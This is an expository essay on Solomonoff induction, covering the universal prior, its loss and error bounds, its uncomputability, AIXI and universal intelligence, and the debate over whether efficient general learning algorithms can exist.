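# Solomonoff induction and whether efficient general learning algorithms exist

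## Solomonoff induction and the question it leaves open

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction whose hypotheses are computer programs. It discards every program that conflicts with the data and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. A program's weight halves for each extra bit of length. Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), a founder of algorithmic information theory, published the theory in 1964 as a general account of how to predict future observations from past ones.

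Solomonoff induction needs little data to learn any pattern that a computer can generate, and the proof takes only a few lines. However, no computer can calculate its predictions. Some researchers treat the theory as the standard that practical learners approach, while others take it as evidence that no universal method of learning exists. Both groups still face the question of how much of this generality an algorithm can keep if it has to run on a real computer.

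### Predicting one bit at a time

In this theory, a source reveals a sequence of bits one at a time. A predictor is any rule that uses the bits so far to assign probabilities to the next bit being 0 or 1.

Many problems fit this format. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives tomorrow's weather, stock prices and the IQ-test series 1, 4, 9, 16 as examples. Classification also fits if the sequence lists each object followed by its label and the task is to predict the next label. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that every problem of inductive inference can take this form.

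The usual score for such predictions is log loss. If the predictor gave probability p to the bit that came next, its loss on that bit is log₂(1/p), measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 0.9 gives about 0.15 and 0.1 gives about 3.3, so confident errors produce large losses. The probabilities for successive bits multiply to give the probability P(x) that the predictor assigns to the whole sequence x. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total loss on x is log₂(1/P(x)). Regret is how much greater one predictor's total loss is than a rival's on the same data.

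Data alone never determine what comes next. Suppose a predictor gives equal initial weight to every possible sequence of a hundred bits. After 0101, half of the sequences that still fit continue with 0 and half with 1. The same is true after 99 alternating bits, so this predictor never learns anything. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes the same point about functions on a finite set, and concludes that any method that makes meaningful predictions must begin with an inductive bias, a preference among patterns that it has before seeing the data. Solomonoff used a bias towards patterns that short programs can generate.

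### Programs as hypotheses

Comparing programs by length requires a fixed programming language. The theory fixes the language by choosing a reference machine. This is a universal computer, which can imitate any other computer when given a suitable interpreter. Formally, it is a Turing machine, an idealised model of a computer, but for this argument it can be thought of as an ordinary computer with unlimited memory.

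The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine produce it. A string of a million ones has very low complexity because a short loop can print it. A typical record of a million coin flips has a complexity of about a million bits because no program much shorter than the record can produce it. Switching to another reference machine changes an object's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter for one machine that runs on the other. Critics doubt that this constant can be safely ignored.

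Programs must be self-delimiting, which means the machine can tell from the program itself where it ends. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous in a dissertation of January 1971, marked the end of a string by doubling every bit and adding 01, so that 101 becomes 11001101. The dissertation is available in English as Levin (2010), *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*. Shorter self-delimiting codes exist, but in all of them no complete program is the beginning of another.

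If the reference machine is fed fair coin flips, the chance that they spell out a particular program of k bits is 2⁻ᵏ, since each bit has a one-half chance of being right. No program is the beginning of another, so the flips can spell out at most one program. The chances therefore add up to at most 1 and can serve as weights. Rathmanner and Hutter trace the idea to two old maxims. The mixture follows Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations, and it follows Ockham's razor, which favours the simplest theory, by giving shorter programs more weight.

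Some programs print a single fixed sequence. Others read further coin flips as they run, and so describe a random source such as a loaded die. Either way, a program p assigns a probability p(x) to every string x, the chance that its output begins with x. The universal prior is the weighted sum

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) × p(x),

where the sum runs over all programs. M(x) is also, on an equivalent definition, the probability that the reference machine prints something beginning with x when its input consists of nothing but coin flips.

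The prediction rule compares the two possible continuations. Write x0 for the string x followed by a 0, and x1 for x followed by a 1. Then

probability that the next bit is 0 = M(x0) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) state the rule in this form in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. The denominator is needed because a program may print five bits and then compute forever without printing a sixth. M(x0) and M(x1) therefore add up to somewhat less than M(x), and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

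The stalling programs are central to Levin's contribution. Solomonoff's 1964 paper offered several versions of the predictor, including one that mixed only well-behaved sources. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the paper's presentation as not fully rigorous. Levin observed that no computable source dominates all the others in the well-behaved class, but he proved that the larger class, which includes the stalling programs, has a universal member. Andrey Kolmogorov, who supervised Levin, and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at Kolmogorov complexity independently of Solomonoff. For Solomonoff, according to Vitányi in *A General System for Machine Learning*, it was a side product of the work on induction. The main result was that one universal distribution can replace any computable prior and yield almost the same predictions.

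### A mixture of three hypotheses

The full mixture has infinitely many programs, but three are enough to show how it behaves. Suppose the only programs are one that models a fair coin (2 bits), one that prints zeros forever (3 bits), and one that alternates 0 and 1, starting with 0 (4 bits). These invented lengths give them weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Suppose also that the data are 0101.

Updating multiplies each program's weight by the probability it gave to the data. The fair coin gave 0101 a probability of 1/16, so its weight becomes 1/4 × 1/16 = 1/64. The all-zeros program gave it probability 0, so its weight becomes 0. The alternating program gave it probability 1, so its weight stays at 1/16, or 4/64. Dividing by the sum, 5/64, gives the alternating program a posterior probability of 0.8 and the coin 0.2. The alternating program gives probability 1 to the next bit being 0, and the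 coin gives it 1/2, so the mixture's probability for 0 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

| Bits seen | Fair coin | All zeros | Alternating | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 01 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 010 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0101 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The alternating rule starts with the smallest share. It draws level with the coin after two bits, because its program is two bits longer and each bit it predicts correctly halves the coin's share relative to its own. One correctly predicted bit always offsets one extra bit of program length. The coin's share never reaches zero. If the fifth bit were a 1, the alternating rule would be eliminated and only the coin would remain. The full mixture would still contain many other hypotheses, including a longer program that alternates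 for four bits and then prints ones.

### From program length to a bound on loss

The central guarantee of the theory follows from one observation about sums. Take any program p, of length k. The universal prior M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of those terms is 2⁻ᵏ × p(x). A sum of this kind is at least as large as any single term in it, so

M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᵏ × p(x) for every string x.

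This property goes by the name of dominance. Inverting both sides and taking logarithms gives

log₂(1/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/p(x)) + k.

The left side is the mixture's total log loss, and the right side is p's total log loss plus k bits. Dividing out the stalled programs, as the prediction rule does, can only lower the left side. The mixture's regret against any program is therefore at most the program's length, up to a constant that depends on the exact definition. Sterkenburg gives the same result for mixtures in general, where the regret against a predictor with starting weight w is at most log(1/w).

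The argument doesn't depend on where the data come from, so the inequality holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out. The penalty also doesn't grow with the amount of data. Against a rival program of 1,000 bits, the mixture's excess loss over a million bits of data averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per prediction, and this bound keeps shrinking as more data arrive. But the guarantee is relative, so if no program of moderate length predicts the data well, the mixture may predict them badly too.

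Hutter shows that any other choice of weights that has a short program can improve on these bounds by at most a constant.

The bound becomes more tangible when the sequence is deterministic, with a k-bit program that prints it exactly. That program assigns the true sequence probability 1 and has no loss at all, so the mixture's total loss over the whole infinite sequence is at most about k bits. Define the error on each prediction as the probability that the mixture gave to the wrong bit. If the right bit had probability p, the error is 1 − p, and 1 − p is never larger than the natural logarithm of 1/p. (At p = 0.9 the two numbers are 0.1 and 0.105.) Adding up over all predictions, the total error is at most the total log loss in natural units. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, of those units. Hence

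total error ≤ k ln 2 + a constant.

For k = 1,000, the right-hand side is about 693 plus the constant. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, enough for a short but intricate program. Over the whole infinite sequence, the probabilities that the predictor assigns to wrong bits sum to no more than this bound. If we instead always guess the bit to which the mixture gives the higher probability, we make only about 1,000 wrong guesses at most, because each wrong guess means the true bit had a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit of log loss.

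The toy mixture can serve as a check. With the three weights scaled to add up to 1, the alternating rule starts with weight 1/7, so the total error on the endless sequence 010101… must stay below ln 7, about 1.95. The actual errors add up to about 1.52.

Hutter notes that for most sources any predictor must make a number of errors proportional to the source's complexity, so no other predictor could improve much on the general bound. For example, a program slightly longer than 1,000 bits can store 1,000 coin flips, print them, and then print zeros forever. Any predictor's total error on the flips will average 500.

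When the source is random, even someone who knows it cannot predict each bit, but the mixture's probability can converge to the true one. Solomonoff proved the first error bound of this kind 14 years after he published the theory, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. In the form that Bauwens and Kuznetsov give, the expected sum of the squared differences between the two probabilities is at most about 0.35k plus a constant. With k = 1,000, that is about 347, ignoring the constant. The expected number of times the mixture is off by more than 0.1 is then below about 35,000, however long the sequence runs. This is a weaker guarantee than the one for deterministic sequences.

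All of this assumes that the whole source has a short program, but often only part of the data is simple. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of learning to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The labelling rule is simple, but any program that generates realistic films would be enormous. The standard bound depends on the length of a program for the films and labels together, so it is too large to tell us much about errors on the labels. Their new theorems partly solve this problem. If the labelling rule has a k-bit program that runs within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of squared errors on the labels is at most of the order of k³ log⁴ k, whatever the films are like. This is much larger than 0.693k, and the sum of unsquared errors has no fixed bound, even when the correct label is always 0, though it grows very slowly at least in the cases that Bauwens and Kuznetsov construct.

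### Data without regard to time

The deterministic bound limits how much data the predictor needs, but not how much computation it does between one bit and the next. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, about 10³⁰¹, and the predictor has to run every one that is a valid program. The data requirement grows in proportion to k, while the number of candidates doubles with each extra bit of program length. The weights also depend only on length, so a program of a few dozen bits could run for longer than the age of the universe before printing anything and still get more weight than a slightly longer program that finishes at once.

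Ebtekar and colleagues, who are proponents of the theory, ignore time and memory in their formal results and say that the trade-off between computing time and data is outside the scope of their paper. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) argue from complexity theory that Kolmogorov complexity cannot be the whole foundation for a theory of efficient learning, because it puts no limit on how long the shortest program may run. Such a theory would also need descriptions with a time limit and an account of how hard it is to find them.

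Computing M(x) exactly is impossible, not just slow, because it would require knowing which programs will eventually print x, and no general procedure can tell a program that is about to print something from one that never will. A computer can approximate M(x) by running more programs for longer, which raises the running total towards the true value. The prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so its approximations may rise or fall along the way. Sterkenburg calls the prediction merely limit-computable, meaning that the approximations converge, but nobody can say at any point how close they are, or even whether the latest one is better than the one before. A different definition would not remove the problem, because the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument to show that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

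### General, simple and efficient

Solomonoff induction can learn any computable pattern, and the amount of data it needs is roughly proportional to the length of the pattern's program. It leaves open whether an algorithm that runs on a real machine can come anywhere near this. The rest of the subject is about whether one learning algorithm can be general, simple and efficient at the same time, and the answer depends heavily on what those three words mean.

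A learning algorithm is general if it can learn every pattern in some broad class, so a claim of generality must specify the class. For Solomonoff induction, the class is all computable sequences and sources. No computable learner can learn all of these, so a computable algorithm can be general only for a smaller class, such as the sequences that some short program prints quickly.

An algorithm is efficient if the time, memory and data it needs grow at most polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The size is the length of the data and of the program that generates the data. If that program is k = 1,000 bits long, an algorithm that takes k² steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ᵏ steps needs about 10³⁰¹. This standard is lenient, because k¹⁰ steps also counts as polynomial. For the same program that is 10³⁰ steps, which would take a machine performing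 10¹⁸ steps a second about 30,000 years. "Practical" is better reserved for the stricter claim that real hardware can run the algorithm.

The shorter a learning algorithm's own description, the simpler the algorithm. By this measure, Solomonoff induction is about as simple as a learner can be, since its definition fits on two lines.

A learning algorithm can easily be both short and efficient if it gives up generality. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, for example, says that after n bits, of which m were ones, the probability that the next bit is a one is (m + 1)/(n + 2). Applied to 5,000 years of sunrises, as Hutter recounts, it put the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215. The rule needs only two counters and one division, and it works well for a biased coin. But it never learns the pattern 010101…, because after every even number of bits it still gives a probability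 of exactly 1/2. Even on an unbroken run of ones, its total error grows without limit, though slowly, reaching only about 13 after a million bits. Adding detectors for alternation, repeated blocks, square numbers and so on would widen the class of patterns it can learn, but each detector would make the algorithm longer.

Simplicity is a property of the learning algorithm, and what the algorithm has learned may be of any size. In the toy mixture, the algorithm weights the programs by length, multiplies each weight by the probability that program gives the data, and rescales. What it has learned after 0101 is the list of posterior probabilities 0.2, 0 and 0.8. With richer data and all programs included, the algorithm stays just as short, while the list comes to reflect every regularity in the data. Complexity theorists routinely distinguish the algorithm from what it has learned. For Goldberg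 and colleagues, a learner takes in examples and outputs a hypothesis, a sampler or a predictor. A short learning algorithm that has processed a lot of data can therefore produce a large and intricate predictor.

An algorithm's length can also be understated. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a short command typed into a computer with an internet connection can fetch software libraries and pretrained language models. A "learning algorithm" that begins with such a command looks very short. But if the downloaded model does most of the predicting, its length should count as part of the algorithm's, unless the reference machine had the model built in from the start.

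## The view that Solomonoff induction is the ideal real learners approximate

Every learner needs an inductive bias, and the choice of bias needs a justification. Defenders of Solomonoff induction believe that Solomonoff justified one for learning in general, and that practical learners succeed to the extent that they approximate his method. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that he solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. They compare the universal prior to Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a short list of axioms within which mathematicians can formulate all of mathematics. The comparison is fair, although having the axioms doesn't make proofs easy to find.

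The most developed defence of the view is the September 2026 paper by Ebtekar and colleagues. It starts from the fact that data alone never determine what comes next, and makes this precise by counting functions.

### No free lunch

Consider the functions that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). Sixteen inputs remain unseen, and each could have any of 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion. Each of the 19 possible values of f(0) occurs in exactly 19¹⁵ of them. The three observations rule out all but one in 6,859 of the original functions, but they don't change the odds for f(0). Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. A learner that beats chance on some functions must do worse than chance on others.

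Most people would still answer 0, because f(x) = x fits. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19, and it gives f(0) = 9. The usual advice from statistical learning theory is to pick a small class of functions, since a small class is unlikely to fit the data by accident. There are 361 functions of the form ax + b, and exactly one of them fits. But there are also 361 cubics that begin with x³ − 4x², and exactly one of those fits too. If we allow every polynomial up to degree three, 19 of them fit, one for each possible answer at 0.

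The class of cubics is rigged, since Ebtekar and colleagues built it after choosing the data. But a theory based only on the size of a class can't distinguish the rigged class from the natural one. Preferring low-degree polynomials doesn't solve the problem, because they are terrible at fitting other simple functions, such as rounding down to the nearest ten. Holding back some data as a test doesn't solve it either. A statistician could keep drawing random functions that fit the rest of the data until one passes the test, but its values on unchecked inputs would still be random.

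None of this shows that the 288 quintillion functions are equally probable, only that the data cannot supply a reason to treat them otherwise.

### Learning from past problems

The obvious reply is that the reason comes from experience. People have met many problems on which f(x) = x was a better guess than a strange cubic, and before that, evolution had shaped their ancestors on such problems for billions of years.

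Ebtekar and colleagues respond by treating the whole history of problems as one more function. We can number the 19¹⁹ functions of the kind above and record which one was correct on problem 1, problem 2 and so on. Predicting the next entry in this record is the same task as predicting f(0), except that the answer can take 19¹⁹ values instead of 19. By the same counting, the possible continuations are split evenly among all 19¹⁹ functions, however many problems the learner has solved.

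The paper illustrates this with a toy model of evolution. In an infinite population, each creature is born with one function and keeps it for life. Every day the environment presents one number, and only the creatures whose function returns that number survive. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the population began evenly spread over all functions, one creature in 19 survives each day. The survival rate is still one in 19 on the fourth day, when the number is new, so three days of selection have removed almost all the creatures without leaving the survivors better prepared.

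A small initial bias is enough to change this. Suppose that one creature in a thousand is born with the function f(x) = x and the rest are evenly spread. After three days, those creatures make up about 87% of the survivors, and about 88% of all survivors live through day four. Selection can amplify a bias very quickly, but it needs one to start from. The paper suggests that chemistry provided this bias in real biology. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that small circuits can compute would have turned up more often than others.

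This part of the argument seems solid if the claim is only that some bias must come first. The paper's title, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, claims a good deal more, and the case for that depends on the next step.

### Preferring what is accessible

The traditional defence of favouring short programs is that simple explanations are more likely to be true. Ebtekar and colleagues do not rely on this argument. They point out that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity, because one can always design a language that gives short descriptions to whatever the prior favours.

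Instead they adapt an idea from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. A learner should aim to do nearly as well as any method it could actually have used, but it need not match a clairvoyant. They measure how accessible a method is by the length of the shortest pointer to it, which depends on what information the learner already holds. For *Hamlet*, a pointer could be the full text, a compressed file, a one-line download command, or the words "Text of Hamlet" for a reader who knows the play by heart. They call all the information a learner holds or can look up its information vantage point.

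Accessibility breaks the tie between the two functions. It is easy to write a predictor that settles on f(x) = x after seeing only f(4) = 4. A predictor that settled on the cubic before seeing all three observations would need the equivalent of those observations in its code.

Access to more text does not always provide more information. In Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", a library holds every possible 410-page book. Some of the books list next year's stock prices, but directions to the right one would be about as long as the book itself.

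Oracle Solomonoff induction makes this precise by giving the reference machine a second input, an endless string q that programs can consult. We can think of this oracle as a snapshot of the web and of every disk the learner can read. M(x | q) is the probability that the machine prints something beginning with x when it can read q and its program is chosen by coin flips. If q is all zeros, this is the ordinary universal prior. If q contains an interpreter for some other programming language, a program can use that language by including only a pointer to the interpreter, so the choice of reference machine matters much less than it does without the oracle.

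### What it takes to beat the oracle version

Suppose a rival predictor has code p. The information that p adds about the data x, for a learner who already has q, is

I(p : x | q) = log₂( M(x | p and q) / M(x | q) ).

This is the number of bits by which the universal predictor's total log loss on x would fall if it could also read the rival's code. Theorem 3 of Ebtekar and colleagues is then

loss of M(· | q) on x − loss of p on x ≤ I(p : x | q) + a constant.

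For every x, the regret against any rival is at most the extra information about the data that the rival's code contains, up to a constant that depends only on the reference machine.

The proof uses a universal predictor that is given p. It can run p with one fixed instruction, so its loss is at most a constant above the rival's. Giving it q as well raises its loss by at most another constant. The rival can therefore beat a universal predictor given both p and q by at most a constant, and the difference in loss between that predictor and one given only q is I(p : x | q) by definition.

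Suppose x is a record of 1,000 coin flips. A rival with those flips in its code has no loss, while the universal predictor loses about 1,000 bits because it doesn't have the flips in advance. Now suppose a rival has a billion bits of code, most of it a photograph unrelated to the data. The older bound increases with the length of the rival's program, so it would permit a regret of a billion bits. The new bound permits almost no regret beyond what the rest of the code contributes.

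Their Theorem 5 shows that, on average, even a clever designer cannot create a rival with the missing information. If a program of r bits produces the rival, with access to q and unlimited coin flips, then the rival's expected information about x is at most r bits plus a constant. The chance of exceeding that limit by ten bits is below one in a thousand. Applying this to human designers requires the physical Church–Turing thesis, which assumes that every physical process, including an engineer's thinking, is computable.

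The paper also proves a more traditional guarantee for data from a computable source, where the regret is at most the complexity of the source given q. It treats this as the weaker result, because a learner's vantage point limits which rivals anyone in that position could build but not how complicated the world is. The best feature of the paper's case is that I(p : x | q) is small for reasons that do not depend on the world being simple. Like the older bound, Theorem 3 is still relative, since it excludes only the possibility that someone with the same information could have done much better.

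### What the bound leaves out

"Information" in these theorems does not include the results of computation. Suppose the data are the prime factors of a publicly known 1,000-digit number. A rival whose code contains the factors predicts them perfectly, yet I(p : x | q) is close to zero, because "factor this number" is a short program and the universal predictor has unlimited time to run it. For a learner with limited time, those stored factors could be a decisive advantage. So Theorem 3 does not show that a real learner loses only to rivals with more information, since it may also lose to rivals that have already done more of the computation.

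Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They remark that, with infinite computation, even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and they suggest that future work should study accessibility under time limits. They say that a learner with bounded resources cannot commit to a universal prior at the start, because it will keep finding new candidate programs, so its bias has to accumulate over time. They recommend their bound as a target for general-purpose AI systems mainly where the system has far more computing power than its rival.

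One way to approximate M(x | q) is to run all programs in parallel and give each program prefix of n bits a share 2⁻ⁿ of the time. This method competes with every fast and short rival, but its running time grows exponentially with the rival's length. For a rival of 100 bits, it takes roughly 10³⁰ times the rival's own running time.

Another limitation, unrelated to time, is that Theorem 3 holds for log loss, which lets a predictor hedge by assigning probabilities near 1/2. If the predictor must instead name the next bit, and an adversary of the kind Putnam described always supplies the other one, every guess is wrong. Either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time. Yet the predictor's probabilities can stay so close to 1/2 that its log loss is barely worse than if it had assigned exactly 1/2 to every bit. The authors call this an important limitation,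 but they doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, since constructing it requires the uncomputable prior itself.

### From prediction to action

Many problems require an agent to commit to actions. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that optimal intelligence may be just optimal inductive inference combined with optimal decision making. Hutter's AIXI is the agent that combines the two.

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that read its actions and print the observations and rewards that follow. AIXI eliminates and weights these programs as Solomonoff induction does. The value of a plan is the weighted average, over these programs, of the total reward the plan would earn up to some final step. Later actions in a plan may depend on what AIXI observes. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result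 and calculates again.

An example with two levers shows why AIXI explores. Suppose only two programs still fit its observations. In the first, 3 bits long, the left lever gives 1 point per pull and the right lever gives nothing. In the second, 4 bits long, the left lever gives 1 point and the right lever gives 2. The first program is one bit shorter, so it is twice as probable. If one pull remains, the left lever is worth 1 point and the right lever 2/3 of a point on average, so AIXI pulls left. If ten pulls remain, always pulling left earns 10 points. Trying the right lever once and then keeping the better one earns 9 points with probability 2/3 and 20 with probability 1/3, or about 12.7 on average. So AIXI tries the right lever without needing a separate rule for exploration.

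In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter describes AIXI as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, able to learn any learnable task and probably better at it than any other unbiased agent. He sees no reason in principle why a one-line equation couldn't capture ideal intelligence, with most of its familiar traits emerging from the equation. He also says that AIXI is more a definition than an algorithm, because it is only limit-computable. His variant AIXItl, which limits time and program length, is computable but hopelessly slow. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), his original paper calls the theory parameterless, although someone still has to choose the reference machine and the final step.

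The same ingredients yield a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), compared ten definitions by psychologists and other experts and found common elements in them: an individual interacts with an environment it does not fully know, and succeeds at some goal by learning. They concluded that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure is

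intelligence of an agent = Σ 2^(−K(e)) × V(e),

where the sum runs over computable environments e, K(e) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and V(e) is the total reward the agent can expect in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that does well only at chess gets credit for one family of environments. An agent that can learn chess, navigation and arithmetic gets credit for all of them, with more weight on the simpler ones.

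Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this measure is only asymptotically computable, so turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. It also gives no independent support to the idea that Solomonoff induction is the ideal, since AIXI maximises almost the same weighted sum by construction. And the weights bring back an assumption that Ebtekar and colleagues avoided. These researchers prefer short programs as predictors because those are the ones a learner can access, but an environment can exist without being accessible to anyone. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Ockham's razor, which seems reasonable.

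The measure also leaves out computing time. Legg and Hutter observe that trying a vast number of solutions until one works might not take much intelligence, and they define intelligence by how quickly an agent adapts. But they count speed in interactions with the environment, so the vast number of solutions AIXI tries between one action and the next doesn't lower its score.

### From infinite to realistic computing power

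*A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky 2021) gives the best-known answer to the question of why an ideal that needs unlimited computation should be relevant to learners that have little. The dialogue is between Blaine, an enthusiast, and Ashley, a sceptical computer scientist.

Blaine uses the example of an essay by Edgar Allan Poe about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess automaton with a man hidden inside. Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a machine's motions follow from one another by necessity, like the steps of an algebra problem, but no chess move follows by necessity from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained how a computer with unlimited power could play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end. Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 1997. According to Blaine,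 Poe was confused about what playing chess consists of, but Shannon understood it. On this view, Solomonoff similarly explained what reasoning about the world consists of.

Ashley objects that practical chess programs also needed new ideas, such as alpha–beta pruning, a way to skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Blaine agrees, and doesn't claim that the rest is mere engineering. He also concedes that Solomonoff induction is harder to approximate than chess. Later Ashley argues that if the mixture works by promoting programs that reason well, then the good reasoning is inside those programs, and the outer formula may not explain it. She notes that natural selection produced human intelligence, but population genetics doesn't explain how intelligence works. Blaine grants this too.

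The commenter gjm thinks the chess analogy is misleading. Shannon's perfect player needs an absurd but finite amount of computation. In the same paper, Shannon also described a limited search that could play decent chess on hardware of the time. Even a Babbage-style machine searching a couple of moves ahead could have beaten some beginners and refuted Poe. Solomonoff induction, however, needs infinite computation. If we limit it to programs below some maximum length, gjm argues, either the maximum is too small to be useful or the whole observable universe could not finish the calculation.

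Even if programs are limited to 300 bits, less than forty characters of ordinary code, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings to check, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe.

gjm divides the path to a practical algorithm into six stages. At stage 0, we have no idea how to do the task. We could do it with infinite computing power at stage 1, a superexponentially large amount at stage 2, a universe full of computers at stage 3, several orders of magnitude more computing power than we have at stage 4, and realistic resources at stage 5. Each step may require a comparable advance in understanding, and Solomonoff induction takes only the first, from 0 to 1, while Shannon covered much more of the distance in one paper.

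One reply to gjm is that the *On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*, a database in which people look up the rule behind a few numbers, is in effect an abridged Solomonoff predictor and is clearly useful. The database is useful, but mathematicians found the rules and entered them.

Another commenter, John Maxwell, doubts that practical solutions usually resemble unbounded ones. With infinite computing power, we could sort a list by trying every possible order until we found a sorted one. For 20 items that means up to 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, while a standard method such as merge sort needs fewer than a hundred comparisons and doesn't search through possible orders. Defenders can correctly answer that the wasteful method at least defines sorting, but a definition is most useful when we can check results against it. A single pass is enough to check that a list is in order, but no one can compute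 how far a predictor is from Solomonoff induction.

The chess story suggests that an unbounded solution can clarify a problem and sometimes lead to a practical method, but it gives no reason to expect that a practical method must follow. Even gjm keeps a weaker version of the ideal as a promising heuristic, in which we prefer the explanation that seems to have the shorter program.

Defenders can also use the oracle to reduce the computation needed, because it shortens the programs that matter. Searching all 40-bit programs means running about a trillion candidates, which is feasible if each one runs quickly. On a bare reference machine, 40 bits can express very little. With today's software libraries and trained models in the oracle, 40 bits could be enough to select a powerful predictor and run it. But those libraries and models then count towards the learner's own length, so the learner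 has to give up simplicity to make the search feasible.

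## The view that no universal learning method exists

Sceptics object to the ideal itself, even if a learner could approximate it efficiently. Sterkenburg, a philosopher at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, starts from a view common among Bayesians, that evidence supports a conclusion only relative to a prior and that nothing can justify the prior absolutely. He argues that Solomonoff induction is no exception, even though its single prior covers every computable pattern, because nobody could use a predictor with that coverage.

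### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 Hilary Putnam criticised Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam thought that a universal method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and that it should itself be computable, since an uncomputable procedure would hardly be a method. He proved that no method can meet both conditions. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof.

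For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it never learns to predict. Each bit of the sequence is 1 if the predictor, given the earlier bits, assigns 1 a probability of at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The predictor therefore gives every actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step. The sequence is computable because a program can generate it from the predictor's code and a few extra instructions. Another predictor that runs this program has no loss, so the first predictor's regret grows without limit.

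Laplace's rule of succession, for example, first gives a 1 the probability 1/2, so the first bit is 1. It then gives another 1 the probability 2/3, so the second bit is 0. That brings the probability back to 1/2, so the third bit is 1. At the fourth step the probability is 3/5, so the fourth bit is 0. The resulting sequence is 101010…, which a short loop can print. We could add an alternation detector, but the improved predictor would still be computable, so the same procedure would build a new sequence that this predictor never learns.

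Ebtekar and colleagues accept this view. They say that every computable predictor can have infinite regret relative to another predictor that takes about the same time to run. Systematically adding such predictors to a mixture makes it much slower, and the enlarged mixture can still have infinite regret relative to a new predictor that takes about as long to run as it does.

How much this matters depends on the predictor. Anybody might come across the sequence that defeats Laplace's rule, but the one that defeats a large and sophisticated predictor would look bizarre and would probably turn up only if someone with a copy of the predictor deliberately produced it. The ideal predictor is uncomputable, so such an attack on it is unlikely, but an opponent can attack a computable approximation with about as much computation as it takes to run the approximation.

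The proof rules out only complete generality. A slow predictor can still learn every sequence that programs can generate within some time limit, because the sequence constructed to defeat it takes longer than that to generate. Shane Legg later used a similar construction to show that powerful predictors must be complex.

### Why semimeasures do not solve the problem

Sterkenburg presents Levin's version of the theory as an attempt to escape this kind of argument. The argument is easiest to see with functions on whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that return an answer for every input, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Then g is computable and always returns an answer, but it differs from every function on the list, so no program can list them all.

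The contradiction disappears if the list may include functions that run forever on some inputs. Then g can be on the list, say as f₇, which implies only that f₇(7) never returns an answer. A program can list these functions by listing all programs.

Levin did the same for probabilities by including the stalling programs, which is why M(x0) and M(x1) may add up to less than M(x). A semimeasure assigns numbers to strings and allows such shortfalls. Levin considered all semimeasures whose values a program can approach from below. A program can list these semimeasures, and their weighted mixture M belongs to the same class, so the class has a member that dominates all the others.

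But a prediction is a ratio, M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), and no program can approach this ratio from below for every x and both possible next bits. Leike and Hutter (2015) give a short argument for this in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. The probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1, so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other. If a program could approach both from below, it could calculate each to any accuracy, so the predictor would be computable and Putnam's argument would apply.

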